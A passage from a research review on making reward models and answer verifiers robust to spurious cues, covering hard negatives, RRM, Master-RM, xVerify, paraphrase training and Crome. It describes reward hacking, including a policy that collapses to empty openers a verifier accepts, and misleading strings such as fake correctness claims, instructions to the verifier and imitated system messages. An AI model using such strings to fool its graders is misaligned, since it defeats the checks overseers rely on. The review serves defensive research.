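| Cue | Rewritten training pairs | Change in preference for the cue | Change in disagreement with people | 95 percent interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
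| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | 750 | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The reward models' preference for the cue fell in all five cases, but their choices moved clearly closer to people's only on vagueness and jargon. Before the repair, the models already chose the sycophantic answer less often than people did and chose the list about as often, so lowering those preferences moved them away from human judgment. The training data contained no hard positives, such as good answers that GPT-4o had turned into lists, to prevent this.

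The repair brought the reward model's preference for longer answers closer to the human rate, but its disagreement with people barely changed. A reward model can choose longer answers nearly as often as people do and still choose different ones than people would.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained reward models on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. Disagreement fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, close to the drops from training on each cue separately, even though there were fewer pairs per cue. The jargon and vagueness pairs might have helped with length, or 500 length pairs might have been enough by themselves. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

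None of these tests used a cue that was absent from training. A stronger study could use the existing data and score each repair on the other four test sets. An even simpler test would score the joint repair on list formatting and sycophancy, which it did not target.

### Answers to other prompts as negatives

Another kind of hard negative can be made without choosing a cue. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used good answers to one prompt as wrong answers to another. These answers keep their length, formatting and phrasing but don't address the new prompt.

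Suppose 60 percent of chosen answers and 40 percent of rejected ones contain bold type. In the original pairs, bold type helps predict which answer people preferred. In the new pairs, an answer written for the prompt always beats an answer written for another prompt, and either answer can come from the chosen or the rejected group. On average, half of the winning answers and half of the losing answers contain bold type, so it no longer helps predict the winner. The same reasoning applies to any cue that depends only on the answer, including cues nobody has noticed.

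The full procedure has four steps:

1. Match each prompt with its own two answers and four answers to other prompts.
2. Label either of its own answers as better than any of the other four. This gives eight new pairs.
3. Label any two of the four misplaced answers as a tie, which gives six more pairs.
4. Run a reward model trained on the original data on a random half of the new pairs. Keep those on which its predicted probability is off by at least 0.2.

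The last step selects hard examples, since a reward model gains nothing from those it already judges correctly and confidently. This left 2.4 million training examples, including the 700,000 original pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which also labels some pairs as ties, reports that every version with ties outperformed the version without them.

In the original data, about 60 percent of chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones, which made length a cue. In the expanded data, chosen answers were slightly shorter on average, although the procedure never measures length. The selection step probably explains this, because a reward model that favors long answers would make most of its mistakes on long misplaced answers. When the resulting reward model picked the best of eight answers, its choices averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 3,072 for the standard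 one.

The researchers also planted a cue by adding the same opening phrase to a tenth of the chosen answers. They trained both kinds of reward model on the altered data and had each pick the best of 8 or 64 answers, some of which began with the phrase. The standard reward model favored answers with the phrase more than the *RRM* model did.

Both length and the planted phrase were present in the training data. Chosen answers that contained the phrase kept it when they were reused as mismatched answers to other prompts, so the new pairs included direct counterexamples. The experiment shows that developers can counter a cue in their data without identifying it, but not what happens with a cue that the data lacks.

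Another problem is that the new pairs reward cues that depend on the prompt, such as word overlap and agreement with the user, because an answer to a different question seldom repeats the prompt's words or agrees with the user's opinion. Random negatives similarly teach a retriever to favor passages that match the question's words. Liu, Xiong and colleagues did not report a test for sycophancy.

With *RRM* training, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. Most of the gain came from the Chat Hard subset, which rose from 51.5 to 65.6 percent, while safety rose from 78.5 to 83.9 percent and reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent. Chat Hard is a weak test of transfer for this method because many of its wrong answers have the same kind of flaw as the *RRM* training pairs. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reuses 419 Chat Hard pairs and classifies 226 of them as off-topic,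 meaning that the wrong answer responds to a different or altered prompt. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which trains a second model to find answers that fool the reward model, also describes using misplaced answers as effective.

### Two families left out of training

The same 419 pairs provide a better test for reward models that have not trained on misplaced answers. In *HARVE*, they form two of five families:

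- Fake authority, such as citations to court cases that do not exist
- Broken reasoning, such as leaving out part of a legal test
- Sycophancy, which here includes dropping caveats that a careful lawyer would keep
- Off-topic answers
- Polished answers that contain errors

The first three families contain questions about law, policy and compliance. For most of these, GPT-5-mini rewrote a good answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, so the average flawed answer was only 1 percent longer. Fine-tuning used 157 of these pairs, mixed with ordinary preference pairs. None came from the last two families.

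Fine-tuning eight reward models with the larger mixture raised their average accuracy by about 5 points on fake authority, 2 on broken reasoning and 6 on sycophancy. The average gain was about 1 point on polished errors, a family of flaws not seen in training. Accuracy on off-topic answers didn't change at all for three of the models.

RM-Mistral, a 7B reward model, responded most strongly, and its results suggest where the gains on unseen families came from. Each cell shows the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the good answer.

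| Fine-tuning data | Fake authority | Broken reasoning | Sycophancy | Off-topic (unseen) | Polished errors (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 79.3 | 78.6 | 47.4 | 71.5 |
| 157 flawed and 471 ordinary pairs | 94.4 | 81.4 | 93.8 | 45.1 | 64.8 |
| 157 flawed and 785 ordinary pairs | 95.0 | 82.1 | 93.3 | 57.5 | 76.2 |

The two mixtures did about equally well on the families in training. On the unseen families, the smaller mixture made the reward model worse and the larger one made it better. Both contained the same 157 flawed pairs, so the additional ordinary pairs seem to account for the improvement. A reward model fine-tuned on ordinary pairs alone would have settled the question, but the paper does not include one.

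This is the strictest separation between training and test families among these studies, but it is imperfect. The ordinary pairs came from the Skywork preference collection, which includes OffsetBias, a dataset designed to reduce biases in evaluators, so some of those pairs may have contained off-topic answers or polished wrong ones. The reward models in Tamber and colleagues' grid trained on the same collection. The unseen families also cover general questions instead of legal ones, so weak transfer could come from the change of subject as well as the change of flaw.

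Liu, Bo and colleagues propose another repair, which changes the last layer's weights and leaves the representations unchanged. It removes the directions in those weights that separate flawed answers from good ones. They take these directions only from the three legal families. Averaged over the eight reward models, accuracy rose by about 6 points on off-topic answers and fell by about 1 point on polished errors. The paper states that the repair improved performance outside its target categories in all eight models, but its results show a decline in three.

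Repairs can have larger side effects on behavior they don't target. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a method that reweights the training data to reduce chosen measures of bias. When the method targeted three measures, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers. But performance fell sharply on prompts that test whether a reward model favors needless refusals. With fifteen targets, including measures for separate domains, accuracy on the hard part rose by 10.2 points.

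## Can a generative verifier learn to reject empty answers it has not seen?

A generative verifier that has a reference answer usually has an easier task than a reward model, because it only has to decide whether the response reaches the same answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers use its verdicts to train reasoning models, giving a reward of 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one.

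A simple program can do the comparison, but it often misses a right answer in an unfamiliar form, such as 45° for π/4. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three such programs on a reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems. Almost everything the programs accepted was right, but on the hardest of four datasets they rejected 12 to 22 percent of the right answers. Verifiers built from language models recover many of these answers, but they also accept some responses that contain no answer. The share of wrong responses that a verifier accepts is its false positive rate.

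### A training run that ended in empty answers

Zhao and colleagues found the problem when a training run failed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the verifier was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or word fragments). When the researchers gave the policy 5,000 new questions, it wrote only the same two-word heading in 94 percent of cases, and nearly all its other responses were openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The verifier accepted about 90 percent of these responses.

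They then tested many verifiers with ten empty responses: three English openers, the word for "solution" in three other languages, three punctuation marks and a blank space. The questions came from five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two covering many subjects. The average false positive rate was 80.6 percent for LLaMA3-70B, 66.8 percent for the verifier from the failed run, 14.6 percent for GPT-4o and 6.0 percent for OpenAI's o1.

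Newer models can still accept empty answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two Qwen models from 2026 on 471 mathematics problems, using one fixed string from each of 14 families of misleading response. Qwen3.8-27B accepted an opener on 1.5 percent of the problems and almost nothing else. Qwen3.6-35B accepted the same opener on 3.2 percent but a single symbol on 84.7 percent. A model that resists one kind of empty response may therefore still accept another.

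### Twenty thousand first sentences

The repair by Zhao and colleagues adds hard negatives to an existing training set:

1. Start with 160,000 examples that another team had published. Each has a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.
2. Sample 20,000 of the questions and have GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each.
3. Keep only the first sentence of each solution, which typically announces what the solver has to find.
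4. Label all of these sentences NO (none matches the ten test responses).
5. Train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples to give the labeled verdict.

The researchers named the result Master-RM and trained a 32B version the same way. A few of the new labels may be wrong because the first sentence of a solution to a very easy question can already contain the answer.

The comparison for the repair is the other team's own verifier, which that team trained from the same 7B model on the 160,000 examples alone. The table shows false positive rates in percent, and the average covers all ten responses and five benchmarks.

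| 7B verifier | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier training | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| The same, plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Most of the improvement came before the hard negatives were added. The average fell by 11.5 points without them and by one more point with them. They mattered more for the worst case, which fell by 19.5 points without them and by another 8.6 with them.

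The large benefit from ordinary training is surprising because the labels came from the same model that had accepted empty responses in the failed run. Most of the training responses were real attempts at a solution, so that model's fault probably had little effect on the labels.

Part of the first drop may also be due to the prompt. The researchers gave the untrained model a general prompt, but gave both trained verifiers one that describes the response as the final step of a solution. The verifiers in the last two rows of the table share a prompt and a base model, so the hard negatives are the most likely reason for the difference between them. However, two teams trained these verifiers separately, and there was no control trained with 20,000 additional ordinary wrong answers, which might also have helped.

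### From openers to punctuation

On four of the five benchmarks, the ordinary verifier's average false positive rate was already 0.1 percent or less, so the hard negatives had almost nothing left to fix. The evidence for transfer comes from the fifth, NaturalReasoning, which has open-ended questions from many fields. These are the average false positive rates on its 5,000 test questions:

| Empty response | 7B, no verifier training | 7B, ordinary training | Master-RM 7B | Master-RM 32B |
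|---|---|---|---|---|
| English openers (three) | 20.7 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| "Solution" in other languages (three) | 7.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Punctuation marks (three) | 16.8 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Blank space | 17.1 | 11.5 | 0.1 | 3.9 |

The English openers test near transfer. Neither version of Master-RM accepted the full sentence that promises a step-by-step solution, which is the opener closest to the training sentences, on any benchmark. The other two openers are short headings that look less like the training sentences but serve the same purpose.

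Punctuation and blank space are less like the training negatives because they contain no words. Learning only to reject GPT-4o-mini's opening phrases would not help a verifier reject them. Yet the 7B verifier's false positive rate fell by about three quarters on punctuation and almost to zero on blank space. The verifier seems to have learned something closer to a general rule that a response without an answer is wrong.

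That rule covers all ten test responses and is also part of the task. It would not necessarily help with responses that include an assertion of correctness or copy the format of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also point out that they tested only openers, and that misleading phrases, such as a claim to have checked the result, can come late in a solution.

The 32B version is less clear evidence of transfer. It did best on English openers, as one would expect if the negatives helped most with similar text, but there is no 32B verifier with ordinary training to compare it with.

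The researchers also found new openers by searching 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to the originals. One fooled GPT-4o on half of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They published results for the new openers only on GPT-4o, although these openers would have made a useful second test of the repair.

### Did the repair make the verifier too strict?

All 20,000 added examples are negatives, so the verifier might just have become more likely to answer NO. On 2,500 ordinary responses, Master-RM 7B and the verifier with ordinary training agreed equally well with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.91). On 500 responses that people had judged, kappa was 0.90 for Master-RM and 0.91 for the other verifier. Master-RM's accuracy on the public test VerifyBench was 94.5 percent, compared with 95.0 percent for the other verifier. On a harder version of the test, Master-RM was more accurate,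 with 84.4 percent compared with 82.5 percent.

These checks are necessary because a verifier can have a low false positive rate just by being strict. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a mathematics reward model that accepted 2.0 percent of wrong responses but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

A more specific worry is that the verifier had learned to reject anything short. The agreement tests could not reveal this because their responses were full solutions. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) later gave the published Master-RM correct responses made from the reference answer itself, and it accepted 99.75 percent of them. These responses serve as hard positives, and the high acceptance rate makes it unlikely that the verifier relies on length alone.

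### Prompts can matter as much as training

Zhao and colleagues also tried two changes that need no training. In one, they had the verifier reason step by step before its verdict and took the majority verdict of five attempts. In the other, they left the question out of the prompt, so the verifier saw only the response and the reference answer. The table gives average false positive rates over the five benchmarks, in percent.

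| Verifier | Standard prompt | Reasoning and majority vote | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 40.4 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 50.9 | 11.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9 | 41.5 | – |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 69.4 | – |

Reasoning helped three of the models but made the smallest Qwen model in the table much worse, raising its rate on GSM8K from 12.8 to 87.6 percent.

Removing the question was far more reliable. It brought the untrained 7B model close to the 1.1 percent that another team reached with 160,000 training examples. But the method is limited because some answers make sense only alongside the question. On NaturalReasoning, the 72B model still accepted half of the empty responses.

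Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false positive rate varied irregularly with model size. The 0.5B model had the lowest rate, but its verdicts hardly agreed with GPT-4o's (a kappa of 0.10), so it was not really judging the answers. Rates were high at 1.5B and 3B, low at 7B and 14B, and high again at 32B and 72B. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare their own answer with the reference, which would explain why removing the question helps.

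Huang and colleagues found no such rise. In their tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2 percent of misleading responses on average, compared with 3.7 percent for the 7B model. Different prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues left out the question for models without verifier training, and their prompt told the model to reject nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, the 72B model's average acceptance rate on the three mathematics benchmarks also fell to between 0 and 2.8 percent.

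### Thirteen families of misleading response

The test by Huang and colleagues covers a much wider range than ten empty responses, with 13 families including symbols, random characters, claims that the answer is correct, instructions to the verifier, and text that imitates a system message. For each of 471 mathematics problems, they drew one response from every family, and none of the responses solves the problem.

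They also fine-tuned their own verifier. They asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to judge ordinary responses, kept the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o, and trained the model on about 20,000 of them. Its precision on a set of difficult ordinary cases rose from 68 to 73 percent, and its recall rose from 49 to 62 percent. The table shows the percentage of misleading responses that it and other verifiers accepted.

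| Verifier | Reasons before the verdict | Average over 13 families | Worst family |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 12.3 | 25.5 |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | Yes | 18.8 | 35.0 |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | Yes | 7.7 | 28.5 |
| xVerify (0.5B) | No | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| xVerify (3B) | No | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate on ordinary responses but also more likely to accept misleading ones in 11 of the 13 families. The largest increase was for imitation system messages, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.7 to 32.5 percent.

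This seems to contradict the other result, in which ordinary verifier training removed most errors on empty responses. Prompts are again part of the reason, since Huang and colleagues showed the question to fine-tuned verifiers but not to the untrained ones. The experiments that removed the question suggest that this difference alone could have raised the fine-tuned model's false positive rate. The training sets also differ, since one had 160,000 examples with one-word verdicts and the other had 20,000 with reasoning before the verdict.

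A family's average acceptance rate can also hide a serious weakness. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3 percent of the responses in the symbol family, where each problem came with a randomly chosen symbol. When Lyu and colleagues gave the model one particular symbol from that family on every problem, it accepted that symbol 69 percent of the time. A repair that lowers the average for a family may therefore barely change the acceptance rate for one of its members.

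### Generative and discriminative verifiers

The two xVerify models resisted every family. Huang and colleagues call them discriminative because they give a verdict directly, and the others generative because they write out their reasoning first. To explain the gap, they suggest that misleading text can steer a generative verifier's reasoning before the verdict, and that training on right-or-wrong labels alone may teach a model to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

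Some evidence supports the first explanation. In one example they print, the response is a single opening bracket. In its reasoning, the fine-tuned verifier treats the bracket as a set containing the reference answer, judges the two equivalent and accepts the response. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a policy with General-Verifier as the judge. When a response broke off before giving an answer, the verifier supplied one in its reasoning and approved the response.

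However, giving a direct verdict is not enough to stop a model from accepting empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B gave direct verdicts under the standard prompt of Zhao and colleagues and still accepted two thirds of them. Master-RM also gives a one-word verdict, so it is discriminative in this sense, although its developers call it a generative reward model. The verifiers that resist best both give direct verdicts and have been trained extensively on labeled verdicts. Since xVerify is the only discriminative verifier in the comparison and has its own training data, the results cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the training.

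xVerify's resistance also held up when a policy trained against it. Huang and colleagues paired the 3B version with a rule-based program and trained a policy for 550 steps. The reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts. With their own fine-tuned verifier, the two had separated after about 450 steps. In the later experiments of Lyu and colleagues, none of the six policies trained against the 0.5B version learned to exploit it, even though the researchers had first taught the policies to produce misleading responses.

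### The repaired verifier on strings found by a machine

Li and colleagues ran the most useful later test of Master-RM. They had six general-purpose language models generate short strings that could plausibly appear where a solution belongs, and kept those that changed a verdict from NO to YES. These include ordinary words, fragments of chat formatting and imitations of the headings in the verifier's prompt. They then tested the strings on Master-RM and on the verifier with ordinary training.

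The table shows the percentage of questions on which at least one string succeeded, averaged over four benchmarks. This is harsher than averaging over strings, because one successful string is enough for a question to count.

| Test | Ordinary training | Master-RM |
|---|---|---|
| The ten empty responses | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Machine-found strings as the whole response | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Machine-found strings after a wrong answer | 0.0 | 0.0 |

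On the new strings, the 20,000 hard negatives made almost no difference. Both verifiers were far more robust than the general-purpose models, which failed on more than 90 percent of questions in 22 of 24 tests, but that robustness came from training the two verifiers shared. They had little room left to improve, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Some of the remaining failures may not be errors, because a few strings contain digits and a verifier would be right to accept one that included the answer.

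The test in the last row partly fills the gap that Zhao and colleagues left, since it places the misleading text at the end. It used 200 questions and about 830 strings, each following a short statement of a wrong answer. Neither verifier failed once, so the test does not show that the hard negatives were needed. It also does not include longer solutions that claim to have checked their own work.

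Li and colleagues wrongly describe Master-RM as having trained on the ten test responses.

### The variety of the negatives

Li and colleagues also repaired a weaker verifier, Omni-Judge, which is based on Llama 3. They trained it on strings found with Llama models and tested it on 572 strings found with other models. The repairs differed only in the strings used as negatives. The table again counts a question as a failure if the verifier accepts any test string.

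| Strings in the training negatives | Failures on new strings (%) |
|---|---|
| No repair | 30.4 |
| All 265, sampled without regard to type | 32.3 |
| All 265, with nine types given equal weight | 10.0 |
| Ten, covering all nine types | 4.0 |
| The ten that had fooled the most questions | 98.2 |
| The ten empty responses of Zhao and colleagues | 15.0 |

Variety mattered more than quantity. Training on the ten most effective strings removed nearly all failures on strings from the Llama models but left the verifier much worse on new ones. Choosing only the hardest negatives can evidently backfire when they all share a weakness. But each row comes from a single training run, and one string that always succeeds can push a result close to 100 percent, so the exact order of the better repairs is uncertain.

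Much of the gain from balancing the types is probably near transfer, though it looks like transfer to unseen families. When the researchers sampled without regard to type, 99 percent of the failures on one benchmark came from strings that imitate the heading above the reference answer. The training pool contained at most two strings of that type. Giving every type equal weight repeated those few examples many times, so the verifier had trained on the type that caused most of those failures.

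The choice of negatives mattered less for verifiers based on Qwen. Training on unbalanced strings lowered Qwen3-30B's failure rate from 98.3 to 0.4 percent on strings from other model families. A second search with a different random seed then produced 3,954 more strings, and the retrained verifier failed on 10.3 percent of questions.

The best sign of transfer to empty answers comes from the same verifier. The researchers used it to train small policies on mathematics problems, in 20 runs before the repair and 20 after. It approved 11,594 empty responses before the repair and 74 afterward, although the repair had targeted other kinds of string. Some of this drop may have come from the policies producing fewer empty responses once the verifier started rejecting them. Testing both versions of the verifier on the same empty responses would show how much of the change was in the verifier.

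## Can training remove cues that nobody has named?

Most repairs start from a fault that developers have already found. To protect a model against faults they haven't found, developers need other evidence of which examples are misleading. Researchers have looked for this evidence in what a weak model gets right, in rewrites that should leave an answer's quality unchanged, in automated searches of the training data, and in differences between human raters. Each source makes some cues easier to catch than others, so a method can favor particular cues even when nobody has listed them.

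### Examples that a weak model gets right

The debiasing methods from language inference use a bias-only model to pick out examples that a cue can solve, and researchers have to know the cue to build that model. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, replaced it with a weak copy of the main model:

1. Train a copy of BERT for several passes on a small random part of the training data. For MNLI, they used three passes over 2,000 of the 392,000 examples.
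2. Use this shallow model to predict the labels of the other training examples, and record the probability it gives to each correct label.
3. Train the main BERT model with an existing debiasing method, treating a high probability as a sign that a surface cue can solve the example.

Sanh and colleagues proposed a related method in 2020. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) groups it with other product-of-experts methods that train an auxiliary bias-only model.

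The procedure assumes that networks learn surface cues before they learn the task. To check this, Utama and colleagues added a digit to the hypothesis in 30 percent of MNLI examples. The digit matched the correct label in 60 to 90 percent of those examples, depending on the experiment. Early in training, BERT correctly classified every test example with a matching digit and almost none with a misleading one.

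A digit is an unusually simple cue, but shallow models also picked up real ones. Ten shallow models trained with different random seeds were right on 79 to 85 percent of the examples that word overlap could solve and on 56 to 59 percent of the others. They were right on 72 to 77 percent of the examples that cues in the hypothesis alone could solve and on 48 to 50 percent of the others.

The second number in each comparison is above the roughly 33 percent expected from guessing among three labels, so the shallow models could solve many examples without the cue in question. They may have used other cues or learned some real inference. This points to a weakness in the method, which reduces the weight of those examples in either case.

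The table compares main models trained with a hand-built bias-only model to those trained with the shallow model. HANS tests whether a model relies on word overlap. The fact-checking test checks whether it relies on phrases in a claim, such as "did not", that predict the label without the evidence. BERT without a repair scored 61.5 percent on HANS and 63.1 percent on fact checking.

| Debiasing method | HANS, cue named | HANS, shallow model | Fact checking, cue named | Fact checking, shallow model |
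|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 68.6 | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 68.5 | 66.2 | 65.3 |
| Confidence regularization | 69.1 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 66.1 |

Leaving the cue unnamed did little harm here. On pairs of questions with high word overlap, reweighting raised the F1 score on non-duplicates from 17.6 to 51.2 with the named cue and to 69.9 with the shallow model. The score on duplicates rose slightly with the named cue but fell from 48.7 to 43.7 with the shallow model, because the main model now labeled too few of these pairs as duplicates.

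A better test of generality is accuracy on other inference datasets, where different cues may matter. Utama and colleagues tested confidence regularization on four of them. When the method targeted word overlap, accuracy rose on two and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.4 points. When it used the shallow model, accuracy rose on all four, by an average of 1.1 points. These gains are small, and the datasets differ in more than their cues, but the results show no sign that the method led the model to rely on a worse shortcut.

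The repair also depended on keeping the easy examples at a low weight. Because the shallow model flagged so many examples, the researchers tried gradually raising the weights of flagged examples during training. A modest increase recovered part of the lost accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples. In an experiment on question pairs, they restored the full weights by the end of training, and performance on the difficult pairs fell back to the level of the unrepaired model, which showed that BERT could still learn the shortcut late in training.

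The training procedure did not require anyone to specify word overlap, so the cue was unnamed in that sense. The training data still contained it, along with some counterexamples, and BERT learned it quickly. The shallow model would miss a cue that takes far more than 2,000 examples to learn. The compression theory of Marty and colleagues predicts that such cues exist.

### Equal scores for paraphrases

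A reward model has no fixed set of labels, but developers can ask it to give the same score to two versions of an answer that are equally good. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, did this with paraphrases written by Llama-3-70B. For an answer $y$ with a rating $s$ and a paraphrase $\tilde y$, the loss is

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

They set $\alpha$ to 10. If an answer scores 3.0 and its paraphrase scores 2.5, the second term is 2.5, the same penalty as missing the rating by about 1.6 points.

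To test the result, the researchers altered the prompts and answers in RewardBench in 28 ways. Some alterations add typing errors, quotation marks or irrelevant strings, and others target one subject. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, for example, the result appears in a box in every correct answer and under a heading in every wrong one. When they swapped these formats, the accuracy of an existing reward model could fall from above 95 percent to 73 percent.

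The table shows the percentage of pairs that a standard reward model and the paraphrase-trained one ranked correctly.

| Part of RewardBench | Original, standard | Original, paraphrase-trained | Altered, standard | Altered, paraphrase-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

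Wu and colleagues emphasize the drop from original to altered text, which shrank in all four parts. It still shrank with paraphrases left out of the test, from 15.9 to 8.3 points on Chat and from 21.9 to 16.6 on Reasoning. This looks like considerable transfer, since typing errors and swapped formats are unlike paraphrases.

But the drop in accuracy from original to altered text can shrink because accuracy on the original text has fallen. On Chat Hard, the drop became about 8 points smaller, and just over half of that came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On Safety, the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate on both the original and the altered text. In the three parts other than Safety, accuracy on altered text rose by 3 to 4 points, which is useful but much less than the change in the drop suggests.

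It is also unclear whether tolerance of paraphrases caused the gain. The training reduced the accuracy lost when test pairs were paraphrased from 5.0 to 1.4 points on Chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on Safety. But the loss hardly changed on Chat Hard, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, and grew on Reasoning, from 4.9 to 5.5. In those last two parts, the reward model improved more on alterations it had never seen than on paraphrasing, the one it had trained on. Perhaps the penalty makes scores less sensitive to small differences of every kind, which would also explain the lower accuracy on the original pairs. Comparing the penalty with another way of smoothing the scores could test this.

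Nobody chose typing errors or answer formats as targets, so the gains extended to unnamed cues. However, the paraphraser determines which surface properties vary in training. A paraphrase usually keeps an answer's approximate length and its attitude toward the user, so there is little reason to expect this training to correct a preference for padding or flattery, and the 28 alterations don't test for either.

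### Why another test found almost no benefit

Tamber and colleagues also trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, and found that edits still fooled them more than 90 percent of the time. Medium-strength training raised the number of edits needed to fool the models by 26 to 31 percent, but stronger training did not reliably raise it further. For each prompt, they computed the rank correlation between training strength and the number of edits needed, where 1 would mean that each increase in strength made the reward model harder to fool. For paraphrase training, the correlations were 0.14 for simple edits, 0.01 for gradient-guided swaps and 0.09 for language-model-guided swaps. For training on simple edits, the corresponding correlations were 0.92, 0.86 and 0.67.

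The two studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues chose their alterations without looking at any reward model's scores, and usually applied the same kind of alteration to both answers in a pair. Tamber and colleagues altered only the rejected answer, using a search of up to 512 steps to find edits that raised its score.

The same training could succeed on one test and fail on the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that each small edit changes a score by at most 0.2 points, and that paraphrase training lowers that limit to 0.1.

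- In a fixed test with one edit to each answer, the gap between the answers can change by up to 0.4 points before the training and 0.2 after it. A pair with a gap of 0.3 could flip before but not after, so accuracy on altered text improves.
- In a search, the edits add up. If the good answer leads by 2 points, a search that keeps only helpful edits needs just over 10 of them before the training and just over 20 after it. Both numbers are far below 512, so the success rate doesn't change.

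Wu and colleagues expected something like this, writing that alterations learned against a particular reward model would probably do more damage than theirs. The studies also differ in training data, paraphrasers and penalty weight, and neither team ran the other's test on its own reward models. The difference between average and worst-case edits is therefore the most likely explanation, but it is unproven.

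The image–text experiments suggest another reason for the weak result. Training on ordinary paraphrases did not stop those models from penalizing small edits either. A paraphrase rewords the whole answer and reads naturally, while a search introduces a few odd words.

### Editing the qualities that should matter

Paraphrasing tries to change the surface and leave the quality alone. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* takes the opposite approach with a method called Crome, which changes the quality and lets the surface vary as it will:

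1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the qualities that matter in an answer, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. An improved answer ranks above its original, and a worsened one ranks below it.
3. The procedure pairs two answers with an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie, since neither answers it.
4. It keeps the new pairs that a standard reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

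The loss for a tie with a score difference of $\Delta$ is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. If one answer is longer or has more headings, the reward model can lower the loss only by giving that answer no credit for the extra length or headings on that prompt.

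Gemini's writing style could have become a cue, as the rewriter's style may have in Bharadwaj and colleagues' length repairs. Crome partly avoids this because it labels improved rewrites as preferred and worsened ones as rejected. If the two kinds are about equally common, the style doesn't predict the label.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models trained from Gemma-2-9B with the Bradley–Terry loss. *RRM* is the earlier method that uses answers to other prompts as negatives.

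| Training | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| *RRM* | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Most of Crome's advantage over *RRM* is in safety. That gain could come from less reliance on shortcuts, but it could also come from Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer safe, which the reward model learns from the rewritten pairs.

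The researchers also recreated the altered pairs of Wu and colleagues, which Crome had not trained on. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits, accuracy on the altered pairs was 60.0 percent with standard training, 64.7 percent with *RRM* and 67.9 percent with Crome. Crome also led *RRM* by 2.6 points on the original pairs, so most of its 3.2-point lead on the altered pairs reflects better accuracy in general. The gap between original and altered text was 20.6 points with standard training, 17.9 with *RRM* and 17.3 with Crome.

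*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also gives a theoretical reason to expect protection against many cues at once. Its analysis assumes that every quality and cue is either present or absent, that the true reward depends only on a few qualities and their pairwise combinations, and that each edit changes exactly one quality. With enough edited pairs, the lasso, a standard statistical method, can then estimate the true reward. The number of cues affects the error bound only through the square root of a logarithm, so increasing the total number of qualities and cues from 10 to 1,000 multiplies that part of the bound by only about 1.7.

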